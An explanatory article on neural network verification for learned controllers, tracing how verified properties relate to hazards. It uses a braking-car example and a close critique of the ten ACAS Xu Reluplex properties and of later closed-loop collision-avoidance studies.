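# Where the safety properties verified in learned controllers come from

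## Properties, learned controllers and hazards

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science in which researchers describe a system and its requirements mathematically and use algorithms to check whether the system meets them. A verifier tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property. If that property has little to do with how a machine could injure someone, proving it does little to make the machine safer. The choice of property nevertheless gets less attention than the proof. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) remarked in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers had written surprisingly little about it, even as interest in verification grew.

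A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its speed or its distance from an obstacle, and issues commands to brakes, rudders or motors many times a second. Engineers write the rule for choosing commands by hand in a conventional controller, while a learned controller gets its rule from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network until its outputs fit example data or earn a high score in simulation. Some learned controllers take only a handful of numbers as input. Others turn camera images directly into steering commands, as in an experimental self-driving system from Nvidia that Seshia and colleagues cite. Many vehicles combine a trained network that detects objects in images with a conventional controller that acts on what the network detects.

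### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier takes three things: the network, a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition P picks out a set of inputs, and the postcondition Q states what the outputs must satisfy for all of them. If f is the function that the network computes, the property is

∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)).

A verified property must hold for all inputs that satisfy its precondition, while testing checks only some of them. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a small network, with two inputs and three internal units, whose purpose is hard to guess from its weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). On these three tests it looks like a network that picks the larger of two numbers, with an error of at most about 0.2. If the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 100, and the postcondition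 is that the output is within 1 of the larger input, the property is false because the network returns 107.9 for (100, 0).

A verifier can return a counterexample, such as the input (100, 0), or a proof that no counterexample exists. It can also run out of time or memory and return neither, which leaves the property open.

Bollig's example shows why tools run out of time. Each internal unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the on-or-off state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to analyze. Three units allow at most eight such patterns, so a verifier could check each one, but three hundred units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, and the tool has to discard nearly all of them in bulk by computing bounds on what each unit can output.

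A property of this form is an open-loop property: it concerns the network alone, over its inputs and outputs. A closed-loop property concerns the network together with the machine it steers, over time. Seshia and colleagues write one for an automatic emergency braking system:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ]

Here G means "at every moment", and Δ is a minimum safe distance. To prove this property, a tool needs a model of how the car responds to the brakes and how the objects around it move, and it has to track the car and the network together through many control steps. A closed-loop property relates more directly to the harm people want to prevent, but proving it takes more computation and relies on a model that may be wrong.

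### From a loss to a property

Safety engineers start from the losses they want to avoid and work back to the hazards that could lead to them. The example losses in the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), as the Eclipse Foundation reproduces them, include death or injury, damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it, and failure of the mission. The description of a loss should not name a component or a cause. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a state or condition of the system that will lead to a loss if it coincides with certain worst-case conditions in the environment. Designers can influence the state of their own system, but they have little control over worst-case conditions such as a child in the road or a gust of wind.

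Teams find hazards by several methods, including HAZOP and STPA. In HAZOP, they apply guide words such as NO and MORE to each part of a design. In STPA, they work from losses to the commands that could cause them. They then derive safety requirements from each hazard, and a system that meets them prevents the hazard or limits its effect. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for these requirements: a controller shall provide a command in one context, shall not provide it in another, and shall provide it within a set number of seconds of an event. Traceability means that someone has recorded the whole chain from the loss, through the hazard and the safety requirement, to the property that the verifier checks.

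A car with a learned braking controller illustrates the whole chain. Every 0.1 s, the network receives the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the car's speed v, and returns a brake command between 0 (none) and 1 (full). The loss is death or injury. The hazard is that the car is moving towards an obstacle closer than the car's stopping distance. Whether a collision follows depends on the surroundings. For example, the obstacle might be a deer that runs off.

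A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a) metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that manage 6 m/s², that is 400/12 = 33.3 m. The controller acts only once per period, and in 0.1 s the car covers another 2 m, so it has to begin braking at 35.3 m. The safety requirement is to brake fully before the obstacle is closer than that, at whatever speed the car is going. As a property of the network:

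for all v from 0 to 20 and all d from 0 to v²/(2·6) + 0.1v, the brake command is 1.

Suppose a verifier proves that the network satisfies this property. On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car then needs 400/6 = 66.7 m to stop, plus the same 2 m, or 68.7 m in all. The network brakes at about 35 m, as the property requires, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

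The proof is still correct. The 6 m/s² in the property is an assumption about tyres and roads, which a verifier cannot check. The network also receives no measurement of how slippery the road is, so retraining it on the same two inputs could not make it brake early only in the rain. The engineers could replace 6 with 3, but the car would then brake fully at nearly twice the necessary distance on every dry day, with some risk of a collision from behind. They could instead add a sensor. Either way, they have to make the decision during hazard analysis, before the verifier runs.

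The property's second gap is that a network that returns full braking for every input satisfies it. To rule that out, the engineers need a companion property, based on Thomas's other template, stating that the controller shall *not* brake fully when the road ahead is clear. They also have to decide how clear the road must be for this property to apply.

### The squared term

Many verification tools also cannot accept the braking property as written, because it contains v² and they accept only linear constraints. A linear constraint multiplies each input by a constant and adds the results, so it can include 0.1v but not v². The specification language in Bollig's lecture notes, for example, is based on linear real arithmetic.

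One way around this is to replace the curve with a straight line above it. Between 0 and 20 m/s, v²/12 never exceeds 20v/12, so it would be enough to prove that the network brakes whenever d ≤ 1.77v. But at 10 m/s the line requires full braking at 17.7 m, when 9.3 m would be enough, so a well-trained network that is rightly not yet braking at 15 m fails the check. Using four shorter lines, each covering a band of 5 m/s, reduces the excess to about half a metre at most, but requires four queries and some care where the lines meet.

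Another way is to build better tools. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of control actions already proved safe in a logic for physical motion, and derives from it the conditions the network must satisfy. These conditions can be nonlinear, so the method splits a hard query into simple ones for existing linear tools, approximates the nonlinear parts, and reasons exactly only in regions where a counterexample may lie. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, it proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the regions of failure in others.

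Analysts may be tempted to check local robustness instead. For a reading of 50 m and 20 m/s, this could mean requiring the same decision for every reading within half a metre and half a metre per second. The precondition is a small box, and every constraint is linear. An analyst can generate a thousand such properties from a thousand recorded readings without considering braking, but a network that never brakes would pass them all because its decision never changes.

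### Four origins of a property

The formula of a property does not record why someone wrote it. For a learned controller there are four places it can have started.

A safety property can come from a hazard. For the braking property, someone identified a dangerous state and worked out what the network must do to keep the car out of it.

A safety property can come from an engineering requirement that has no particular loss behind it. For example, the brake command must stay between 0 and 1 because the actuator accepts no other values, and it may change only by a limited amount per period because passengers find abrupt changes in braking uncomfortable. These properties are worth proving, since a violation would annoy the customer or stall the machine. In some cases a violation would also affect safety, but nobody derived the property from that risk.

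A third possibility is agreement with a reference behaviour. Engineers often train a network to replace something that already works, such as a lookup table or a hand-written rule, and the natural property to verify is that the network gives the same command as the original. A network proved to agree with the original is as safe as the original, but it also repeats the original's mistakes. If the table was designed for dry roads, a network that copies it faithfully has the same limitation, and the proof will not reveal it.

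Finally, a property may be chosen for convenience. It may be easy to write, like the small box around one reading. It may be easy to prove, because an analyst picked it after the tool timed out on a harder version. Or it may be useful for comparing tools, which mainly requires that some tools can settle it within the time limit and others cannot.

One property can have more than one origin. Consider the property that, at a given speed, a shorter distance never leads to weaker braking. An analyst could derive it from the hazard of hitting an obstacle, copy it from the old controller's behaviour, or pick it because it fits on one line, and all three could be true at once. The straight-line version of this property also has mixed origins, since its content came from the hazard but its shape came from the input format. This makes origins hard to establish from a published proof. A rationale written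 after the proof can look just like one written before it, so a record of the chain is much better evidence when it predates the property.

### Classes of specification

Seshia and colleagues instead sort properties by meaning. They collected the properties that other researchers had stated or implied in the literature on designing, attacking and verifying networks, and arranged them in eleven overlapping classes. The right-hand column below adds a counterpart for the braking car, or for a camera that serves it.

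| Class | What it requires | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| System-level specification | A condition on the whole machine in its surroundings | The moving car always keeps its distance from objects |
| Input-output robustness | Small input changes leave the output alone, near one input (local) or everywhere (global) | Half a metre of sensor error does not flip the decision |
| Input-output relations | A precondition on inputs guarantees a postcondition on outputs | Full braking below the threshold distance |
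| Semantic invariance | Inputs with equivalent meaning give the same output | The camera network detects a car wherever it appears in the image |
| Monotonicity | Ordered inputs give ordered outputs | Less distance never means less braking |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not sway the decision | None; loan decisions are the usual case |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs in use come from the distribution used in training | Roads in service resemble the training roads |
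| Coverage criteria | A set of tests activates certain conditions | Tests reach every speed band |
| Temporal specifications | A network with memory behaves correctly over time | Once full braking starts, it lasts until the car stops |
| Specifications on learning algorithms | The training procedure and its software work correctly | The training program computes its updates without errors |
| Semantic robustness | Scenes that are similar in meaning give similar outputs | A pedestrian half a step to the left gets the same response |

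Seshia and colleagues also distinguish trace properties from hyperproperties, which bears on how hard a property is to verify. A single run of the system can violate a trace property, while showing that a hyperproperty is violated takes two or more runs. Most input-output relations are trace properties, as is robustness around one fixed input. Monotonicity in a braking controller is a hyperproperty, because refuting it requires comparing two readings and the commands that followed. Global robustness is a hyperproperty for the same reason. Seshia and colleagues expect that two-run properties are in theory not much harder to verify than trace properties, and the query language in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) lets a single query apply networks more than once.

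Because the list comes from the literature, it includes only properties that people had thought to state by 2018. Only the system-level class is tied to harm by definition, and a property in any other class could have any of the four origins. For instance, a local robustness property could trace to a real hazard if an engineer knew the error range of a distance sensor and showed that a flipped decision within that range would cause a crash. The paper is cautious about robustness on its own, noting that some misclassifications matter more than others and that the relevance of an attack on a network is unclear until someone works out its effect on the whole system.

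A safety requirement for a whole system is hard to translate into a property of the network inside it. Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification very hard, if not impossible, to write for a network that mimics human perception, because no one has a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. The braking requirement for the whole car is simple by comparison. In earlier work, members of the same group derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level requirement, but they describe the result as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, which falls short of a specification of the network. An analysis can therefore trace a loss to a clear property of the car without producing a property to verify in the network.

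### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Whether people can write specifications good enough to be worth proving is disputed, and not only for cars. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that people can. They propose giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, which describes how its outputs affect the surroundings, a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier. Their scale of specifications runs from none (level 0) to a complete encoding of everything humans might want (level 7), with hand-written specifications of limited properties at level 3 and of comprehensive ones at level 6. They call writing specifications "routine in automated controller design", citing collision avoidance in robotics and controllers that keep a physical system inside a safe region. They concede that this gets harder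 in more open settings, and that formally defining "harmful" advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed model of the world. For self-driving cars they suggest a ranked book of rules, plus a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains outside the planned scenarios. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, narrows the claim further in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She replies that a specification need only mark out the states a system must not enter, and that with a simple backup controller it can be enough to prove that the advanced one never goes beyond where the backup can recover. She expects AI tools to help find gaps by generating counterexamples, and she does not think the approach suits chatbots.

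Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, not to the world, and that notions such as harm or misinformation resist definition. His test case is the self-driving car, which still has no guarantee against crashing despite a great deal of spending and work with formal methods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called it "risible" to claim that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and asked for a demonstration. One commenter on Dickson's essay complains, with some justification, that it attacks a stronger proposal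 than that of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose targets include modest ones such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The braking car supports both sides in part. Its safety property took only one line to write, contrary to what the sceptics' strongest statements would suggest, but it failed in the first rain because of a number that no verifier checks. For controllers with a narrow job, the useful question is whether the properties people prove cover the hazards, which can be examined case by case.

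## Ten properties for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a new generation of the warning systems that all large commercial aircraft must carry. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of an experimental version that runs on neural networks. Developers of verification tools have used them ever since to compare their tools.

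### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks one other aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5° per second), and strong left or strong right (3° per second). Seven inputs determine the advisory: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

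The designers of ACAS X compute its advisories in advance by solving an optimization problem that weighs the risk of a midair collision against unnecessary alerts. For ACAS Xu, they stored the result in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. The set of networks that Katz and colleagues checked was trained to replace this table and takes up less than 3 MB.

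That set has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 s. Each network therefore needs only the five remaining inputs. It has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU units, the same on-or-off kind as in Bollig's example. Its five outputs are scores for the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

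Developers had already tested ACAS X in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for a network, since it could give a wrong advisory for an input between any two tested points.

### Three categories of property

Katz and colleagues drew their properties from three categories:

- The system does not give unnecessary turning advisories.
- Alerting regions are uniform. On a map that colours each possible position of the intruder by the resulting advisory, an area of "strong left" should contain no specks of anything else.
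- Strong alerts do not appear when the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for a long time.

None of these three categories mentions a collision. A network that answered "clear of conflict" to every input would satisfy all three, since it would never turn unnecessarily, its map would have a single colour, and it would give no strong alerts. The paper does cite collisions as a reason for verifying the networks, because a wrong advisory at an untested point could lead to one. Some of the ten properties go further than the categories and require the network to react to a nearby intruder.

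### The properties and their results

The properties give distances in feet, speeds in feet per second, angles in radians and times in seconds. Katz and colleagues specified which networks each property applies to.

| No. | Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone, the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 h |
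| 2 | In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 h |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 h |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone, the advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 h |
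| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 h |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False | 11 h |
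| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is strong left, even if the previous one was weak right | 1 | Proved | 28 h |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is clear of conflict (for a different network from property 6) | 1 | Proved | 5.5 h |

Counting each network separately, this makes 171 checks, which ended in 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts.

The algorithm, also called Reluplex, avoids trying all 2³⁰⁰ on-or-off patterns. It lets units temporarily break the rule that links their input to their output, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for a unit that keeps needing repair. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off. The program calculates in floating-point numbers, and although Katz and colleagues monitored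 the rounding error, they could not guarantee that it never affected a result.

### Property 1 and its numbers

With its numbers filled in, property 1 is:

distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145, intruder speed ≤ 60 ⇒ clear-of-conflict score ≤ 1,500.

In this property, the drone is about 17 km from the intruder and flies slightly faster than the speed of sound at sea level. The intruder moves at no more than 66 km/h, which is too slow for most aeroplanes to stay in the air, so it would be something like a balloon. These inputs make up about one five-thousandth of the range that the networks accept.

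Even there, the property does not determine which advisory the drone receives. If clear of conflict scored 1,400 and strong left scored 1,300, the drone would receive strong left, because the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues list the bounds in an appendix without explaining them. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a tool that passes specifications to several verifiers, contains a clue. The networks do not receive their inputs in feet, because the training procedure first shifted and rescaled every input to a similar range. The tutorial has to write the properties in those rescaled units, and its numbers imply that the conversion for distance is to subtract 19,791.091 and divide by 60,261. The odd-looking bound then becomes

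(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6.

The two speed bounds become 0.45 and −0.45. In property 3, the drone flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more, and both bounds become exactly 0.3.

Judging from the arithmetic, someone seems to have picked round numbers in the network's units and converted them to feet afterwards. The minimum distance in property 1 is exactly 0.6 in those units, which would be a strange coincidence if an engineer had calculated it from closing speeds and turn rates. This explanation does not cover every bound. The distances in property 3, 1,500 to 1,800 ft, are round in feet, and the threshold of 1,500 is round in the units of the score.

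### Where each property probably came from

Katz and colleagues do not say where the individual properties came from. The origins in this table are editorial judgements based on each property's wording, its bounds and the networks it applies to.

| No. | Likely origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convenience | Only the ranking of the scores decides the advisory, so nothing in flight depends on the figure of 1,500 |
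| 2 | Engineering requirement | It discourages unnecessary turns, with no particular loss behind it |
| 3 | Hazard | Two aircraft are about to meet head-on |
| 4 | Hazard | The drone is about to run into a slower aircraft from behind |
| 5 | Reference behaviour | It demands one exact advisory, as expected in a uniform region of the map, where avoiding a collision might allow others |
| 6 | Engineering requirement | It rules out unnecessary turns |
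| 7 | Engineering requirement | It rules out strong turns when there is no urgency |
| 8 | Reference behaviour | Katz and colleagues judged its failure by comparison with the lookup table |
| 9 | Reference behaviour | Like property 5, it demands one exact advisory |
| 10 | Engineering requirement | It rules out unnecessary turns |

Properties 5 and 9 are the hardest to classify. An analyst could derive both from the hazard of a midair collision, which would raise the number of hazard-based properties from two to four out of ten. Properties 3 and 4, the two already counted, account for 84 of the 130 proofs, so the hazard-based share is larger by proof than by property. But even their link to a hazard is a guess, because Katz and colleagues record no loss, hazard or safety requirement to which any of the ten properties can be traced.

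The bounds of properties 3 and 4 also make them weaker than they sound. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. If the drone began a strong turn immediately, it would move about 22 ft sideways in that time. A useful property would require an alert much earlier. Property 4 leaves 3 to 9 seconds, enough for a strong turn to move the drone about 280 to 2,100 ft sideways. But it applies only when both aircraft have exactly the same heading, so the proof does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by even a hundredth of a degree.

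The choice of networks is also odd. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from properties 3 and 4, those for which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least 60 s. This seems reasonable because the aircraft will have passed each other long before they reach the same altitude, but the same reasoning applies to the twelve networks with 60 s or more and a different previous advisory, which were kept. The selection probably reflects the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advisory.

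### Two failures

Katz and colleagues also use that tendency to explain why property 2 failed. They checked the property on the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn. On 35 of them, Reluplex found inputs for which clear of conflict had the worst score, even though the intruder was 17 km away and nearly stationary. They later decided this was acceptable. They write that the networks are strongly biased towards the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may receive another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

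A bias towards the previous advisory only partly explains the result. It explains why weak left ranks above clear of conflict when the last advisory was weak left. But property 2 fails only if all four turns rank above clear of conflict, and the bias does not explain why the three that the network had not just advised would do so.

The decision may have been right, but readers can't check it from the paper. If an analyst had written property 2 because a needless turn could take the drone into the path of other traffic, accepting the 35 failures would have required showing that such turns are short or happen only where there is no other traffic. Engineers also revise properties derived from hazards. For example, the straight-line version of the braking property fails on some good networks. But they can check whether the revised property still prevents the hazard. Katz and colleagues had only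 their own expectation of how the system should behave, and they changed it when the networks did not meet it.

Property 8 applies to the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and loss of vertical separation is 100 s away. The intruder is behind the drone and to its right, and both fly fast in nearly the same direction. The property requires the network to advise either clear of conflict or weak left, but after 11 hours Reluplex found an input for which it advises something else. Katz and colleagues report that the network's output differs from the lookup table's at this input, that simulations had also shown the discrepancy, and that retraining would address it.

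When a network fails a check against a reference behaviour, its output can be compared with the reference. Here the table supplied the correct answer, so the failure was easy to judge. The comparison does not show whether the error is dangerous, and with 100 s left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, it could be harmless. A proof of property 8 would also not have shown that the table itself is safe, which other researchers have studied separately.

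Property 8 also allows the network to continue advising weak left, an exception for the same bias that Katz and colleagues cited to excuse the failures of property 2. If they had expected the bias when they wrote property 2, they could have made a similar exception there, and a failure would have been more informative.

### The purpose of the paper

Katz and colleagues were presenting a verification method, not carrying out a safety assessment. Their claimed contributions are an algorithm, a way to encode networks and properties for it, the details that make it fast, and an evaluation showing that it can handle networks ten times larger than existing methods could. Earlier specialized tools had managed a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 units. A property used to demonstrate such a method mainly has to be hard enough to test the tool and plausible enough to interest readers.

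To compare Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers, Katz and colleagues also used eight properties unrelated to flight. These had the form "this output is at least c" and were tested on two arbitrarily selected networks. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 s, while the best of the other solvers solved three with a limit of four hours each. Compared with these properties, the description of the ten ACAS Xu properties as "realistic" is fair for most of them. Katz and colleagues also suggest combining Reluplex with earlier work on the lookup table to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

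Later descriptions were less careful. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), by some of the same authors, describes the same work as verifying "safety properties" of the controller. That term fits properties 3 and 4, but it fits property 1 only loosely.

### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also checked one of the networks for local robustness, which they call a safety consideration. They chose five arbitrary input points and tried five values of δ, the largest change allowed in any one input.

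| Point | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robust | Robust | Not robust | Not robust | Not robust |
| 2 | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust |
| 3 | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust |
| 4 | Robust | Robust | Not robust | Not robust | Not robust |
| 5 | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust |

Katz and colleagues give no unit for δ. The same number applies to distances, angles and speeds, so it presumably refers to the rescaled inputs, in which case 0.025 corresponds to roughly 1,500 ft, 9° and 30 ft/s. This is probably much more than the error of any sensor the drone would carry, so all five points did well. But they do not connect δ to a sensor, or the five points to situations where a changed advisory would matter.

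The six negative results are not necessarily faults either. A collision-avoidance system has to switch from one advisory to another somewhere, and any point close to the switch fails for a large enough δ, even if every advisory is correct. Katz and colleagues accept that robustness will differ between points and that someone will need to set an acceptable threshold for each, but they do not suggest how to choose it. An analyst could choose one for a particular encounter by working out how large the sensor errors might be and whether a different advisory would still keep the aircraft apart.

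### Nine years as a benchmark

The CAISAR tutorial calls ACAS Xu "a de facto benchmark for machine learning verification" because the networks have few inputs, and their inputs and outputs have a clear meaning. The tutorial lists three guarantees that someone might want from the system, including that it never issues an advisory that may result in a collision. None of the ten properties states this guarantee, and the worked examples that follow are properties 1 and 3.

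The ten properties were still in use in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition turned them into 186 instances, each consisting of one property, one network and a time limit of 116 s. That limit keeps the whole set within the maximum of six hours per benchmark. In 2017 some of the same checks had taken days. ACAS Xu was in the competition's regular track, so at least half of the participating teams voted for it.

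The number of checks grew from 171 to 186 because the competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, following later work by the original authors. This adds nine networks to property 2 and, to both properties 3 and 4, the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. In those three, the aircraft pass each other about a minute or more before they could be at the same altitude. Clear of conflict is arguably the right advisory there, but the extended properties forbid it.

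This hardly matters in a competition between tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns ten points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample. The original authors had declared the violations of property 2 acceptable, but finding one earns as many points as proving that the drone will react to an aircraft straight ahead.

Another team in the competition cites ACAS Xu as an example of a benchmark that covers only part of the state space. Property 7 is an exception, since its precondition admits every input its network accepts, but it is also the only property for which Katz and colleagues obtained no result. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the input range. That fraction is only a rough guide to how much the proofs leave out, because dangerous encounters also take up little of the range.

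Some researchers now consider many of the established benchmarks too easy or too hard to reveal differences between modern tools. One response in the 2026 competition was Relusplitter, which rewrites the networks in existing instances, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they give the same outputs but are harder to analyze. For the ACAS Xu instances, the tools still have to prove the properties from 2017.

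## Collision itself as the property for ACAS Xu

Aviation has a precise definition of what ACAS Xu should prevent. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 ft (152 m) apart horizontally and less than 100 ft (30 m) apart vertically at the same moment. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, call avoiding this "a much more important property" than the ten that Reluplex checked. As a closed-loop property, it is:

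G [horizontal distance ≥ 500 ft or vertical distance ≥ 100 ft]

Two aircraft 400 ft apart have not touched, but a gust or a small turn could make them crash. A near mid-air collision is therefore a hazard in Thomas's sense, and the loss is a destroyed aircraft and the deaths of people on board or below. The property is that this hazard never occurs, so few steps separate it from the loss.

No controller can avoid a collision from every starting point. If two aircraft are 600 ft apart and flying head-on, it is too late to avoid one. Analysts therefore have to choose which encounters the property covers, and they need a model of how both aircraft move.

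### One second of an encounter

The studies of ACAS Xu use similar models. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and a loop repeats, usually once per second:

1. The system computes the distance and the two angles from the aircraft's positions and headings.
2. The network for the current situation picks an advisory. If both aircraft stay at the same altitude, only the five networks for zero seconds until loss of vertical separation come into play, one for each previous advisory.
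3. The drone turns at the advised rate until the next advisory.

Simulating one encounter this way is easy, but a proof has to cover infinitely many. A tiny difference in position can change the advisory, which changes both the drone's path and the network that runs next.

When the property to verify is that the aircraft do not collide, analysts don't have to decide what the network should advise in each situation. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) verified the whole system for this reason in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They argue that engineers usually cannot write a complete specification of a network, because its training data show the right behaviour only at separate points.

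### Forward from the first sighting

Clavière and colleagues start when the drone's sensors first detect the intruder, at an assumed range of 8,000 ft. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, the drone flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, and the measurements are perfect. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 small boxes, each covering 80 ft of the detection circle and about half a degree of intruder heading. For each box, their program works forward:

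1. A solver computes a region that is guaranteed to contain every state the two aircraft can reach during the next second.
2. A network verifier bounds the five scores over the current box, which shows which advisories the network might choose.
3. If several advisories are possible, the program follows each one separately. Five branches could become 25 a second later, so it merges similar ones until at most five remain.
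4. If no region touches the 500-ft circle around the drone before the intruder leaves sensor range, the starting box is safe.

The program's regions include every state the aircraft could reach, so its proofs hold at every instant. A failed proof is inconclusive because the regions also include states the aircraft would never reach. When a box failed, the program split it into eight and tried again, up to two times. After about 12 days, it had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The figure was around 75% for intruders approaching from the left or right, and 85 to 100% for those from other directions.

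The other 9.7% are undecided, and no controller could have made all of them safe. In this model, an advisory takes effect one second after the measurements it is based on. If the intruder appears straight ahead and flies directly at the drone, the hardest possible turn moves the drone only about 490 ft to the side by the time they pass. This is a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises, and it results from the choice of 8,000 ft. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the partial result in a monitor that could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state that wasn't proved safe.

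Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analyzed ten encounters, most of which start with the aircraft 43,736 ft apart. They chose the speeds and angles so that the aircraft would collide if neither turned. In one encounter the intruder catches up with the drone from behind, and in another the two meet head-on. Two tools tracked every position the drone could reach from a small starting region, and both proved all ten encounters safe.

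These proofs cover a narrow range of conditions. The starting region was ±100 ft in each direction for one tool and ±5,000 ft by ±200 ft for the other, and the speeds and headings were single values. If the drone flies 1 ft/s faster than specified, the proof no longer applies. The analysis used only the five networks for equal altitude, with an advisory every two seconds. With the first tool, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also skipped the early part of each encounter, in which the drone flies straight. When the intruder came from behind, that tool ran out of memory, so they had to drop the uncertainty in one direction.

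### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, searching for an encounter that could have led to it. Their analysis covers all 45 networks, every heading, drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. The two aircraft must start more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the networks' operating range. The other assumptions favour the system: the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly.

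To make the search manageable, they round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. The rounded system has finitely many inputs, so their program can run the network on each relevant one and needs no network verifier. The search has five steps:

1. Divide the near-collision states into cells. With a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 cells, which also record the last advisory and whether the aircraft are closing vertically.
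2. Take a cell whose last advisory was, say, strong left, and undo one second of that turn. This gives exactly the states from which the aircraft could have come.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these states, and discard those for which the advisory would not have been strong left.
4. Repeat this for the remaining states, one second at a time. If none remain, the collision cannot happen. If some remain once the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, there is a complete path from a permitted start to a near mid-air collision.
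5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, make the grid finer and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a near mid-air collision in the original system. It usually found one in less than a minute.

In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately advises a turn, but the drone is too slow to get away. A longer operating range might fix this, though the networks would probably need retraining. Bak and Tran worry more about a case in which an intruder is catching up from behind and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight. The system turns the drone back into the intruder's path. If the system had been switched off, the two aircraft would have missed each other.

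A third encounter lasts 159 s, with a slower intruder flying at 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone and the angle giving its direction jumps from −π to π. The intruder has barely moved relative to the drone, but the network receives a very different input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

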